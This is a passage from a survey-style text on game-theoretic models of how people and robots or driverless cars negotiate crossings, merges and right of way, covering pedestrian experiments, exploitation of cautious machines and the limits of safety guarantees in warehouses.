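When two planners settle on different equilibria, replanning sometimes resolves the mismatch. *ALGAMES* (2021), which describes a solver for games with constraints, simulates two cars merging on a ramp. Each car plans for itself, and the researchers gave the two planners very different initial guesses. Most of the mismatches soon disappeared. In the others, each car tended to stick to its own equilibrium, so waiting longer would not necessarily have helped.

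Peters and colleagues have the robot infer which equilibrium people are following. It starts the Fridovich-Keil solver from many different initial strategies to find a range of equilibria. As people move, it raises the probability of the equilibria that predicted their movements well and lowers the probability of the rest. The robot then plays its part in the most likely one. In simulations with several people, this improved the robot's predictions and lowered all players' costs.

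The method assumes that the people have already agreed among themselves and that the robot should adapt to them. This lets people choose who passes where, but the method needs some movement to learn from. If a person also tries to adapt to the robot, both may switch sides at once.

*Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) gives each player a probability distribution over paths instead of a single path. Its algorithm finds an equilibrium that reduces the whole group's expected collision risk by at least a guaranteed amount. This guarantee is only an average, so it does not protect each person.

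A robot can also prepare a separate plan for each equilibrium, with all the plans beginning identically. At the aisle crossing, the robot starts 4.5 metres from the worker's path and can still stop in time until it is 0.525 metres away, so it has 2.65 seconds to watch the worker before choosing whether to go or yield. If it then goes only when the worker is at least 0.96 metres from its path, and keeps checking as it crosses, a wrong guess about the equilibrium wastes time but does not cause a collision while the robot is moving, provided the worker stays within the assumed speed limit. Postponing the choice is harder when the two meet head-on in a corridor, because any sideways movement already favours one way of passing, so the robot has to slow down to gain time.

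## How people choose when a machine approaches

A robot that waits to see what a worker will do still needs a model of how people choose. Nash and leader-follower games usually assume that each person picks the action with the highest payoff (payoffs in this section are rewards, so higher is better). But people misjudge speeds, fail to think through what the other side will do, and sometimes give way out of politeness.

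### Noise, limited foresight and concern for others

In a noisy-choice model, people choose better actions more often, but not every time. Dai and colleagues use the standard formula in their lane-changing planner:

P(a) = e^(λQ(a)) / Σ e^(λQ(a′))

Q(a) is the total reward the person expects from action a, and the sum is over all available actions. The rationality coefficient λ has the same role as β in the merging model of Tian and colleagues. The higher λ is, the more reliably the person picks the best action.

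In the crossing table, a person who goes instead of yielding gains 1 point if they have seen the machine yield and loses 99 points if they have seen it go.

| Situation | Person goes, λ = 0.05 | Person goes, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine visibly yields | 51% | 73% |
| Machine visibly goes | 0.7% | About 1 in 10⁴³ |
| Both choose at once, both noisily | 24% | 4.1% |

The last row is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses noisily and correctly anticipates how noisy the other's choices are. Both players go with the same probability. They therefore collide in about one crossing in 17 when λ is 0.05 and one in 580 when λ is 1, compared with one in 10,000 in the exact mixed equilibrium.

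Neither value of λ gives believable numbers in both of the first two rows. At 0.05, people choose almost at random when the way is clear, and at 1, nobody steps in front of a moving machine. In the formula, a mistake becomes rarer the worse its consequences are, which is reasonable for someone weighing up a risk but not for someone distracted by a phone.

Level-k reasoning limits how far people think through each other's choices. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues used it to divide pedestrians into careful and unconcerned. In the crossing game, level-1 players yield, while level-0 and level-2 players go. Two level-2 players collide because each wrongly expects the other to yield. A Nash equilibrium excludes such mistakes by assuming that both players' expectations are correct.

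Dai and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their car uses each nearby driver's actions to estimate that driver's level, from 0 to 2, and rationality coefficient. It also earns extra reward for actions that reduce its uncertainty. One available action is to move half a metre towards the next lane, which may show whether a driver there will make room. In simulation with half-second steps, the extra reward raised the accuracy of the estimates from 81% to 87.5% with one other driver, and from 79.8% to 82.5% with two.

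A third change adds concern for the other player. The person maximises their own payoff plus w times the other's, so w is positive for a considerate person and negative for a competitive one. In the crossing game, this person goes only if the chance that the other player goes is below

(1 − w) / (100(1 + w))

The threshold is 1% for a selfish person (w = 0), 0.33% at w = 0.5 and 3% at w = −0.5. At w = −1, the person cares only about doing better than the other player and always goes, because a crash hurts both equally.

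According to *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), many studies report that reciprocity and altruism make game-based behaviour at intersections without signals more robust and more compatible with people. However, pedestrians may not care about delaying an empty car.

### Sequential Chicken with real people

Researchers have tested Sequential Chicken on pedestrians more directly than any other game. On each turn, each player chooses "slow", which amounts to yielding, or "fast". If only one player chooses "slow", the tie is broken and both move fast from then on.

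Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, showed that when a car and a pedestrian can signal only through their positions, optimal play must include some chance of a collision. If the car were certain to yield in time, the pedestrian would never have a reason to yield. To choose among the game's several equilibria, Fox and colleagues proposed starting with an equal mixture of the reasonable ones, then letting each simulated player adjust repeatedly to the other until their strategies settle.

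To apply the model, researchers must estimate the values of a crash and of saving one turn. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, began with a board game for 16 people in pairs. On each turn, both players secretly chose a card marked 1 or 2, then moved that many squares. Each pair played three games as if commuting to work. In three more games, the first player across won two chocolates and the second won one, but neither got any after a collision. Collisions were more common when chocolate was at stake. In both versions, the best-fitting crash penalty was close to zero.

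In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues had nine pairs play the game by walking on a floor marked with 40-centimetre squares, with a turn about every two seconds. The players' choices now implied that a crash was as bad as two-thirds of a turn's delay. The researchers suggest that participants felt safe in a laboratory, did not much mind bumping into each other, and may have treated the game as a race. A race corresponds to a negative w, so the low crash penalty may partly reflect competitiveness.

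In *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (Camara, Dickinson and colleagues, 2019), 11 people wearing virtual-reality headsets crossed a road as a car approached that could slow from 30 to 15 kilometres per hour but never stop. They crossed before the car in only 9 of 55 encounters. The fitted crash penalty equalled 7.5 turns of delay, which the researchers took as a sign of greater realism. But each turn lasted 0.02 seconds, so the penalty, taken literally, made a crash only as bad as a delay of 0.15 seconds, which is less than on the marked floor.

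Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, reported what appears to be the same experiment, with 6 crossings instead of 9, and two additional experiments. This time, the best-fitting values in all three were −330 for a crash and 0 for time. They describe this as valuing crash avoidance 330 times as much as saving time, but no such ratio exists when the value of time is 0. They acknowledge that the data may not distinguish −330 from an infinite penalty.

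The estimates also stayed the same when pedestrians' behaviour changed. Pedestrians crossed first in 9% of encounters in the second experiment and 34% in the third, which used a smaller vehicle that could slow to 4 kilometres per hour. In the model, the vehicle's speed can explain this difference without any change in pedestrians' preferences.

| Setting | Participants | Crash value | Value of one turn | Delay as bad as a crash |
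|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | 16 | About 0 | About 30 | About 0 |
| Marked floor | 18 | −30 | 45 | 1.3 s |
| Virtual reality, first analysis | 11 | −60 | 8 | 0.15 s |
| Virtual reality, later analysis | 11, 9 and 6 | −330 | 0 | None is long enough |
| Real driverless vehicle | 27 | −3 s | Measured directly in seconds | 3 s |

The last row comes from Soni and Fox's 2026 test of a slow-moving vehicle. To keep the encounters evenly matched, they moved the vehicle's starting point closer after the pedestrian won and further away after the pedestrian lost. Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 involved a conflict, and pedestrians eventually went first in 57% of those.

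The safety passenger had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had been testing the passenger's reactions and would have been less aggressive without that protection.

One pattern the games capture well is how yielding changes with distance. In Soni and Fox's data, the chance that a pedestrian had already yielded rose from near zero at 4 metres to almost one close to the vehicle, much as the model predicts. The values in the table are much less reliable, and none of them is a sound basis for deciding how much collision risk a machine may impose on people.

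### Why different payoffs fit the same behaviour

Camara and colleagues estimated these values by working backwards from people's moves. For each candidate pair of values, written θ, a computer solves the game and finds how likely it makes each observed move. Multiplying over all the moves gives the likelihood of the data:

L(θ) = Π [(1 − s) · P(move | positions, θ) + s/2]

The researchers then look for the θ with the highest likelihood. The parameter s is the share of moves that the model treats as coin tosses. Without s, a single move that is impossible in the game would rule out a candidate θ. The best-fitting s was 11% on the marked floor, and 32% and 21% in the second and third virtual-reality experiments. The game therefore explained less of what people did in the more realistic settings.

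Even perfect data on people's choices would not determine every parameter in these models. In the board-game results, only the ratio between the crash and time values seemed to matter. Noisy-choice models have a similar ambiguity, because multiplying every payoff by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

A person's expectations are also hidden. Suppose the crash penalty in the crossing table is C and the person expects the machine to go with probability m. Going is better than yielding only if C × m is below 1. A worker with a penalty of 100 who expects the machine to go 2% of the time will yield, and so will a worker with a penalty of 10,000 who expects it to go 0.02% of the time.

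An experimenter can tell the two apart by letting both workers learn that the machine goes 0.5% of the time. The first worker then goes, while the second still yields. A designer who had only seen them both yield could not have predicted this difference.

In the two gymnasium experiments, walkers gave up their lead less often to the robot that adapted. Their expectations probably explain part of this difference, since they had no obvious reason to mind a collision more in one experiment than in the other.

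Asking people directly only partly solves the problem, because their answers can change. In the second and third virtual-reality experiments, participants said after each encounter whether the car's behaviour seemed more natural than before. Some rejected settings they had approved several times.

### Looking further ahead and seeing imprecisely

In *Explaining human interactions on the road*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested which assumptions a model needs to reproduce five things that drivers and pedestrians are known to do. Their simplest model was a game with short-term payoffs. At each moment, each player predicts the situation half a second ahead and chooses the change of speed with the highest payoff. Progress raises the payoff, while effort, being on a collision course and breaking priority rules lower it.

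| Behaviour | Short-term payoffs | Longer view, anticipating the other's response | The same, with imprecise perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian slows before crossing in front of a yielding car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian starts before a yielding car has stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driver brakes harder than necessary to let a pedestrian cross | No | Yes | Yes |
| Driver speeds up to go first | No | Yes, but weakly | Yes, but weakly |
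| Pedestrian hesitates before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding | No | No | Yes |

Hard early braking works as a signal. A driver who has already slowed enough to yield wants the pedestrian to cross soon so that the car can move on, and braking harder makes crossing more attractive to the pedestrian. A simulated driver who looks only half a second ahead sees no benefit in braking harder, even if the model lets the driver reason about what the pedestrian wants.

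The pedestrian's hesitation comes from imprecise perception. A pedestrian is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate how soon a car will arrive, but a car that arrives earlier than expected is much worse than one that arrives later, so slowing down is sensible. When Markkula and colleagues put the randomness in the decision instead of in perception, walking speeds varied in both directions with no tendency to slow. This counts against the noisy-choice formula, which puts all the randomness in the decision.

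In 7,200 trials, 60 people chose when to cross a virtual road. When a car was yielding, they tended to cross either early or just as it was coming to a stop. The models reproduced this pattern only if the simulated pedestrian also combined successive imprecise observations into an estimate of the car's motion and let evidence for an action build up before committing to it.

The simplest successful model then predicted who would go first in 1,280 encounters between 32 pairs of people, one driving and one walking in linked simulators. Who went first depended on the starting positions and on whether there was a zebra crossing, and the model matched both effects without being tuned to these encounters.

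The winning model still contains a game, since each player considers what the other wants and how the other will respond. The results are evidence against short-sighted payoffs, which Sequential Chicken does not have because its players plan to the end of the encounter. But it has only two speeds and assumes that both players know the exact positions, so it cannot represent a driver who brakes harder than necessary or a pedestrian who misjudges an approaching car. Soni and Fox point out that with very small squares and perfect knowledge, one player would always be slightly closer and there would be no game. The size of the squares therefore partly represents imprecise perception.

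Markkula and colleagues caution that quite different theories might explain the same behavior equally well. Some versions of their model left a driver or pedestrian standing still indefinitely. Their simulated drivers also sped up less than real drivers do, possibly because real drivers want to spare the pedestrian a long wait. If so, a driver could accelerate out of either impatience or consideration for the pedestrian.

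### Merging without payoff maximisation

*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) models two drivers whose lanes join. Each simulated driver makes a plan and uses the other car's motion to estimate where that car will be. The driver keeps the plan until the perceived risk of a collision crosses a personal threshold, then changes it just enough to bring the risk back down. The driver returns to normal driving when the risk falls below a second, lower threshold. The model builds on the framework in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, which argues for going beyond game theory.

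Nine pairs of people drove 990 merges in a simulator, controlling only their speed. Their task was to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. The model reproduced the way people hold a steady acceleration for a while and then change it abruptly. With a lower risk tolerance for one driver, it also reproduced pairs in which that driver did nearly all the work of avoiding a collision. People collided in 28 trials and the model's drivers in 29. In the other trials, the average gap at the merge point was 4.5 metres for people and 4.8 metres for the model.

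This agreement is less impressive than a successful prediction would be, because Siebinga and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the same drivers and chose ten other settings by hand. They also did not test a game model on the same trials. The thresholds are hard to infer for much the same reason as payoffs. When a driver brakes, we learn that the risk exceeded the threshold, but not by how much.

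Psychological models can also predict how long a decision takes, which many games leave out. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, studied drivers deciding whether to turn left in front of oncoming traffic. Drivers accepted larger gaps more often. But they took longer to respond when the oncoming car was more seconds away, while its distance in metres had no such effect. A model in which drivers accumulate noisy evidence until they commit to a choice explained their decisions.

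For a machine, how long a person takes to decide matters as much as what they decide. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers another 0.8 metres during an extra half-second of deciding, and a robot that interprets this movement as a decision to go first may brake unnecessarily.

### Age, beliefs and inattention

Pedestrians also differ in how willing they are to cross. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a Chinese survey of 589 people, in which middle-aged respondents and those who perceived more risk were more cautious about crossing. People who trusted driverless cars more were more willing to cross in front of them. In a virtual-reality study with 20 participants in Leeds, however, trust had no significant effect. Participants who thought a vehicle was driverless were less likely to cross.

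Age can affect perception as well as preferences. Camara, Dickinson and Fox cite a virtual-reality study in which older adults crossed less safely than younger ones and tended to look at the ground instead of the other side of the street. A model that explained this behaviour through payoffs would conclude that older people mind being hit less. The participants in Camara, Dickinson and Fox's own experiments were 19 to 39 years old, so the fitted values provide little evidence about older pedestrians or children.

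Inattention needs its own term in the model. If a share e of people do not notice the machine and keep walking, the chance that a person goes becomes

e + (1 − e) · P(go)

With λ = 1 and e = 1%, about one person in a hundred walks in front of a moving machine, and nearly all who do have not noticed it. A larger crash penalty in the person's payoffs would not change that number.

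## What changes when people meet cautious machines repeatedly

A warehouse worker who crosses paths with the same robots all day soon learns whether they will stop, while a pedestrian meeting a driverless car for the first time has to guess. If the robots always yield, the worker gets 1 point more in each round of the crossing game by going than by yielding. Caution that causes only a short delay in one encounter can therefore change how people behave in later ones.

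This can cause injuries as well as delays, because no machine stops every time. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 crossings a day, and its robots fail to brake for one in every 100,000 people who step in front of them. A robot hits someone about once every 27 years if workers step out in 1% of crossings, but about once every four months if they learn to step out in 90%.

### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

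*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the game of chicken to crosswalks. In a summary for planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball observes that pedestrians usually yield today, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose than the driver, who might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car doesn't get drunk or distracted, and it follows the law, so pedestrians can step out whenever it has room to brake.

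In the crossing table, a pedestrian should walk only if the chance that a car won't stop is below 1%. A pedestrian who thinks 2% of human drivers won't stop should therefore wait, but should walk in front of driverless cars if they think only 0.1% of those won't stop. The pedestrian has to know which cars are driverless, and The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* also reports this condition. If they can't tell, and a third of cars still have human drivers, 5% of whom fail to stop, the overall chance is about 1.7% and the pedestrian should still wait.

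Millard-Ball mainly predicts effects on traffic rather than injuries. Driverless cars would be slow in dense city centres, and some trips would shift to walking and cycling. The cars might also cut in front of one another, since each could count on the other to brake. Cities could respond by fencing off roads and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving pedestrians more of the street.

### A model in which people drift towards what pays

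The model by Zhang and colleagues adds a danger that people don't take into account. Many people and machines meet in pairs over a long period, and in each encounter each side is either conservative or aggressive. In the driving example, where two vehicles meet on a narrow road bordered by gravel, a conservative vehicle slows down and keeps a safety distance, while an aggressive one keeps its speed and ignores that distance.

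Each side's reward is the distance it covers minus a charge for fuel. In what the paper calls a Type A encounter, which resembles a junction with stop signs, the rewards and risks are:

| Own choice | Other side's choice | Own reward | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Conservative | 65.51 | 0.00078 |
| Conservative | Aggressive | 17.93 | 0.00109 |
| Aggressive | Conservative | 96.80 | 0.00109 |
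| Aggressive | Aggressive | −69.23 | 0.00147 |

The risks are 78, 109 and 147 crashes per 100,000 encounters. People see the rewards but not the risks, because crashes are too rare for them to judge the risk from experience and people who crash may stop driving. The machines' designers can estimate both using data from the whole fleet.

Let h be the share of encounters in which people are conservative, and p the share in which machines are. Zhang and colleagues use three rules for how h changes, and a mixture of them. With the Type A rewards, the simplest is

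dh/dt = h(1 − h)(87.16 − 118.45p)

The last bracket is the average reward for being conservative minus the average reward for being aggressive. The factor h(1 − h) appears because people copy others who are doing better, so change is slow when nearly everyone behaves alike. The other rules change the speed of the drift but not its direction.

If the machine is always conservative, p is 1 and the bracket is −31.29. People do better by being aggressive, so h falls towards zero. In the simulation, people start out conservative 90% of the time, which gives about 81 crashes per 100,000 encounters. As they become more aggressive, the crash rate rises to 109.

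The bracket is zero when p is about 0.74, so by symmetry each side is conservative 74% of the time in the mixed Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium is safer than always yielding, but both sides are still aggressive in 7% of encounters. The proposed machine is also conservative 74% of the time, but it gets people to be conservative all the time.

| Machine is conservative | People are conservative | Crashes per 100,000 | Person's average reward | Machine's average reward |
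|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | 109 | 96.8 | 17.9 |
| 74% | 74% | 95 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| 74% | Always | 86 | 52.9 | 73.8 |

At exactly 74%, people earn the same either way, so nothing holds them at "always". The machine therefore has to respond to what people do:

p = 0.74 − G(1 − h)

G is a positive number that sets how strongly the machine reacts. If G is 1 and people are conservative 90% of the time, the machine is conservative only 64% of the time. People then score about 12 points more by being conservative than by being aggressive. As they become more conservative, the machine returns to being conservative 74% of the time.

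Zhang and colleagues choose as their target the stable outcome with the highest total reward among those whose crash risk is below a chosen limit. A stable outcome is a combination of h and p at which people stop changing. This happens when they are always aggressive and p is above 74%, when they are always conservative and p is below 74%, or at any h when p is exactly 74%. They call the set of stable outcomes the "admissible strategy set", which is unrelated to the admissible strategies in task games.

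The proposed machine becomes the safer choice only after people have changed. At the start of the simulation, it would cause about 93 crashes per 100,000 encounters, compared with 81 for the machine that always yields.

Errors in the 74% figure also matter. A machine that is conservative a fixed 70% of the time still makes people careful and ends at 87 crashes. At a fixed 78%, people drift to full aggression and the machine ends at 117 crashes, which is worse than always yielding. Adjusting to people's behaviour greatly reduces the effect of such an error. With G at 1, a machine that aims for 78% by mistake ends at about 88 crashes, but it needs an accurate measure of how people are behaving.

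### When always yielding is safest

In Types B and D, an encounter is safest when exactly one side is aggressive. The example for Type B is a narrow road with falling rocks, where two polite drivers spend longer in danger while they work out who goes first. In Type D, vehicles change lanes at high speed, and a crash becomes more likely if both slow down.

| Type | Both conservative | One conservative | Both aggressive |
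|---|---|---|---|
| B | 147 | 134 | 172 |
| D | 57 | 44 | 77 |

The figures are again crashes per 100,000 encounters. When a machine always yields, people become aggressive, so exactly one side is aggressive. People are exploiting the machine, but their aggression determines who goes first, which gives the lowest risk in the table.

Type C, an ordinary lane change, is less favourable to the proposed method than the paper suggests. There are 58 crashes if both sides are conservative, 73 if one is and 150 if neither is. Always yielding leads to 73 crashes, so it is not the safest option. But people lose so little by being aggressive in this case that, to keep them careful, the machine could be conservative only about 1.4% of the time. It would have to be aggressive in nearly every encounter to reduce crashes from 73 to 72.8.

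The case against always yielding therefore depends mainly on Type A, and on numbers from a simulation in which a "crash" means a vehicle straying onto gravel too fast. The model also assigns the same risk whether the person or the machine is the aggressive one, which is doubtful for a car and a pedestrian because they differ in weight, braking and reaction time.

### Should a machine be aggressive on purpose?

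Zhang and colleagues tested their method only on simulated people. These people choose between two actions and stick to their choice throughout an encounter, whereas a real driver who sees that the other car isn't slowing can still brake. They change their habits only after enough encounters to know how the machines behave. That assumption may fit a warehouse crew, but not a visitor who meets a robot once. The published version leaves the short-term effects on safety to future work.

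Even if the numbers were right, one could object on ethical grounds that the proposed machine endangers careful people to stop them from becoming careless. It ignores its safety distance in about a quarter of encounters, although the people it meets are always careful. This causes about 8 of the 86 crashes per 100,000 encounters. People also lose time, so their average reward is 52.9, compared with the 96.8 they would get by exploiting a machine that always yields.

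*The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, argues that a car that saw a pedestrian and still hit them would create enormous legal problems for the industry. Volvo and Google had already said they would accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles. A manufacturer that accepts liability has a strong reason to avoid all contact, regardless of what pedestrians learn from this.

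Soni and Fox discuss a milder deterrent, in which the machine comes uncomfortably close instead of risking a collision. Because this penalty is smaller, the machine has to use it more often. If a very late stop feels as bad as losing 5 points in the crossing game, the robot would have to stop late more than 20% of the time to outweigh the 1 point a worker gains by stepping out. The robot would then frighten people on purpose, and each late stop would leave less room for a braking error.

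Judging by the Type A numbers, changing the rewards seems to be a better option. People gain 31.29 points by being aggressive towards a machine that always yields. If fines or warnings outweighed this gain on average, people would become careful without any threat from the machine. Crashes would then fall to 78, fewer than under any of the strategies above. Barriers could have a similar effect in a warehouse by making it harder to step out.

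### Do people exploit cautious machines?

Recent evidence from roads is suggestive but has serious gaps. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars to compare human drivers who cut in ahead of the Waymo car with those who cut in ahead of human-driven cars nearby.

| | Ahead of Waymo car | Ahead of human-driven car |
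|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

When Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 kilometres per hour, the typical gap ahead of the Waymo car was still smaller, at 7.51 metres against 9.25. Drivers do seem to accept less space there. But the most dangerous gaps were less common ahead of the Waymo car, which would be surprising if drivers were recklessly taking advantage of it.

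The paper offers two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that won't contest the gap, or they may have correctly learned that the car brakes smoothly and so needs less room. As evidence of exploitation, the paper cites the larger speed difference between the Waymo car and drivers cutting in, and calls this a higher closing speed. But by the paper's own definition, the median driver cutting in was 6.9 kilometres per hour faster than the Waymo car behind, so the gap was growing.

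There are other reasons for doubt. The reported medians for the *smallest* distance during the manoeuvre are 12.1 and 13.2 metres. Both exceed the gaps at entry, which is impossible under the paper's definitions, so at least one measure needs correcting. Alhuraish and colleagues also acknowledge that the Waymo car's tendency to keep a long following distance may affect which gaps drivers can take. The study doesn't follow drivers over time, so it can't show whether they learned anything.

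Earlier field studies leave the same uncertainty. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews reports of drivers merging abruptly in front of automated vehicles and following them more closely than they follow human drivers. Other researchers think these reactions depend on how much a driver trusts the technology, or suspect that the data, which the automated vehicles collected themselves, are biased. Drivers could also be following closely because they feel comfortable behind a predictable car.

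Soni and Fox claim that pedestrians quickly learn to push in front of a robot that always stops, citing a video analysis of automated transport by Madigan and colleagues. The pedestrians who forced three emergency stops in Soni and Fox's own trial are a small example. Zhang and colleagues cite an online experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which most people eventually stopped cooperating with bots that always cooperated, though nobody in that experiment risked injury.

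Safety technology can also change how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), pairs of people remotely drove robot cars in a repeated game of chicken. The dataset, *Chicken game with safety assistance* (2023), covers 150 pairs, 15 in each condition. Drivers had automatic braking, automatic steering, both or neither.

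According to the research laboratory Sony CSL, automatic braking made people give way more often. Automatic steering had the opposite effect and prevented pairs from learning to take turns, even after the researchers switched it off. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (2025), a follow-up with 120 pairs, again found that automatic steering made people more self-interested, even with physical cars, which otherwise encouraged them to reciprocate.

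These drivers were playing against other people, so the experiments don't measure whether people exploit machines. They are evidence against the idea that any safety feature makes people selfish. Drivers with automatic braking still had to settle who would give way, whereas automatic steering made that largely unnecessary.

### When the machine adapts too

In the model by Zhang and colleagues, the machine influences people by changing its own rule. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) tested this kind of influence on real people, though in an abstract game. Payoffs in these experiments are costs, so lower is better.

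Participants moved a cursor to choose a number h and tried to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on h and on a number m that the machine chose and the participant couldn't see. The two costs were

c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm

Each of the three experiments had 20 new participants. In one, the machine adjusted m during each 40-second trial to lower its own cost, at seven speeds. In the other two, the machine's action was a straight-line function of the person's, and the machine changed that function between pairs of 20-second trials. The table gives the outcomes the theory predicts, with costs calculated from the two formulas.

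| Machine's learning rule | Predicted outcome | h, m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps m fixed at −0.2 | Nash equilibrium | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Responds at once with its best reply | Leader-follower, person leads | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimates how the person reacts, then plans around it | Each side correctly predicts the other's reactions | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
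| Adjusts its reactions to lower its own cost | Machine's ideal outcome | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

If m is fixed, the person can only find the best reply to it. If the machine always copies the person, so that m = h, its quick reaction alone makes the person the leader. The person's cost is then 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2.

The last rule changes the slope L in m = Lh. The machine tries two nearby slopes and moves towards the one that gives it the lower cost. By setting L, it determines what each of the person's choices leads to. At L = 5/11, the terms (2/15)h and −(22/75)m cancel, so the person's best choice is h = 0, which is also best for the machine.

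Participants' median actions moved as predicted. With a fixed or fast machine, these actions did not differ significantly from the corresponding equilibrium. With the last rule, the machine's final costs did not differ significantly from its minimum. Under the rule that estimates people's reactions, there was a statistically significant shift in how each side reacted, but not in their actions.

Showing people the costs also affects the outcome. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, repeated the test of slow and fast machines with 30 participants in each version, some of them controlling two numbers at once. Faster machines again moved people from the Nash equilibrium towards the outcome in which the person leads. When one group also saw a map of the costs near the cursor, their choices moved back towards the Nash equilibrium.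 The map showed the costs for a machine that stayed still, so it was misleading when the machine reacted quickly.

A machine can use similar methods on the person's behalf. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave both sides the same cost but showed it only to the person. The machine kept its action fixed in one trial and let it vary with the person's action in the next, then used the person's responses to update its estimate of the best outcome. In the simplest version, the machine's remaining error should in theory halve with each round after the first. The estimates approached the best outcome within ten rounds in that version, which had 80 participants, and in three larger versions with 20 participants each.

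These experiments support the assumption that people adapt quickly to a machine's rule when they can see what benefits them. But the researchers chose the participants' goals and displayed the downside throughout. A warehouse worker sees that stepping in front of a robot saves a few seconds, but doesn't see the one time in 100,000 that it fails to brake.

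## What the models leave out in real workplaces and streets

A robot might not stop for a worker because its brakes are worn, because it detects the worker too late or not at all, or because its model leaves out what the worker is doing. In the avoidance game, the robot in the aisle drives at 1.5 metres per second and always stops before a worker walking at up to 1.6 metres per second can reach it, as long as it starts braking at a gap of 1.485 metres. On a warehouse floor, this guarantee holds only if the sensors, brakes, computer and people all behave as the model assumes.

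### One guarantee on the warehouse floor

If the robot doesn't detect a worker, the worker is missing from the state, and the software plans a path as if the aisle were empty. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) limit the probability of such misses. They run a vision model that draws a box around each obstacle it detects in several hundred sample rooms where the true positions are known. For each room, they measure how much larger the boxes would have to be to cover every obstacle from every sampled viewpoint. They then enlarge all boxes by an amount that would have been enough in, say, 85% of the rooms, with a small correction for sample size. In a new room of the same kind, the chance of missing part of an obstacle is then at most about 15%.

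In tests with chairs, in simulation and on a real four-legged robot, this improved safety by up to 40% over the alternatives. The robot completed somewhat fewer tasks, because larger boxes leave less free space. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still, so a spot marked as free on the robot's map stays marked as free, although a worker could walk into it a second later.

The robot also has to receive the worker's position soon enough to react. In the San Francisco crash described below, a driverless car took 0.53 seconds to command its brakes after a pedestrian landed in front of it. The aisle calculation allows the robot 0.1 seconds. Because the robot and the worker approach each other at 3.1 metres per second, every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 0.31 metres to the safe gap.

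| Change to the aisle model | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 1.485 m |
| Reaction takes 0.53 s instead of 0.1 s | 2.82 m |
| Brakes work half as well | 2.66 m |
| One planning update arrives 0.25 s late | 2.26 m |

Engineers can design for the longest delay and the weakest braking they expect, but the robot then needs more space or has to drive more slowly. With a reaction time of 0.53 seconds, it would have to slow to 0.55 metres per second to keep the original gap.

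It is easy to overestimate how hard a car will brake. After hitting the pedestrian, the San Francisco car slowed at a peak of 1.17 g but an average of only 0.44 g. At a constant 1.17 g it would have stopped in about 3 metres, and at 0.44 g in about 8. Similarly, the steering in the automated car that Leung and colleagues tested took about two seconds to do what the model treated as instantaneous.

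Late computations are a risk even when they are very rare. A filter that checks the robot's actions a hundred times a second makes 360,000 checks an hour, so if one in a million is late, a late check occurs about every 2.8 hours. A separate timer can apply the brakes whenever a result is overdue, but in a fleet of 100 robots, that would cause about 36 unnecessary stops an hour.

The model may also omit something the person does. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) build a model of a driver by repeatedly querying a psychological simulation whose decision cycle lasts about 50 milliseconds. A computer then searches for a winning strategy against that model. The strategy is guaranteed to work only if the driver behaves as the model predicts, so they propose repeatedly testing it against the full simulation and adding any behaviour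 that defeats it to the model. This refinement takes more computation, might never settle on a final model, and cannot reveal behaviour that the simulation lacks. The published case study does not yet include it.

### When several people act at once

Most of the exact avoidance games involve one machine and one person. A second person adds at least four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. Leung and colleagues needed about 70 hours to solve their seven-variable game. With nine grid points for each new variable, their computer would need more than 50 years to solve the game with a second person.

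Engineers can instead solve a separate game for each person and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. This is much faster, but there may be no such action. If a worker walks towards the robot while someone on a cart follows close behind it, the game with the worker may require the robot to brake, and the game with the cart driver may require it to keep moving.

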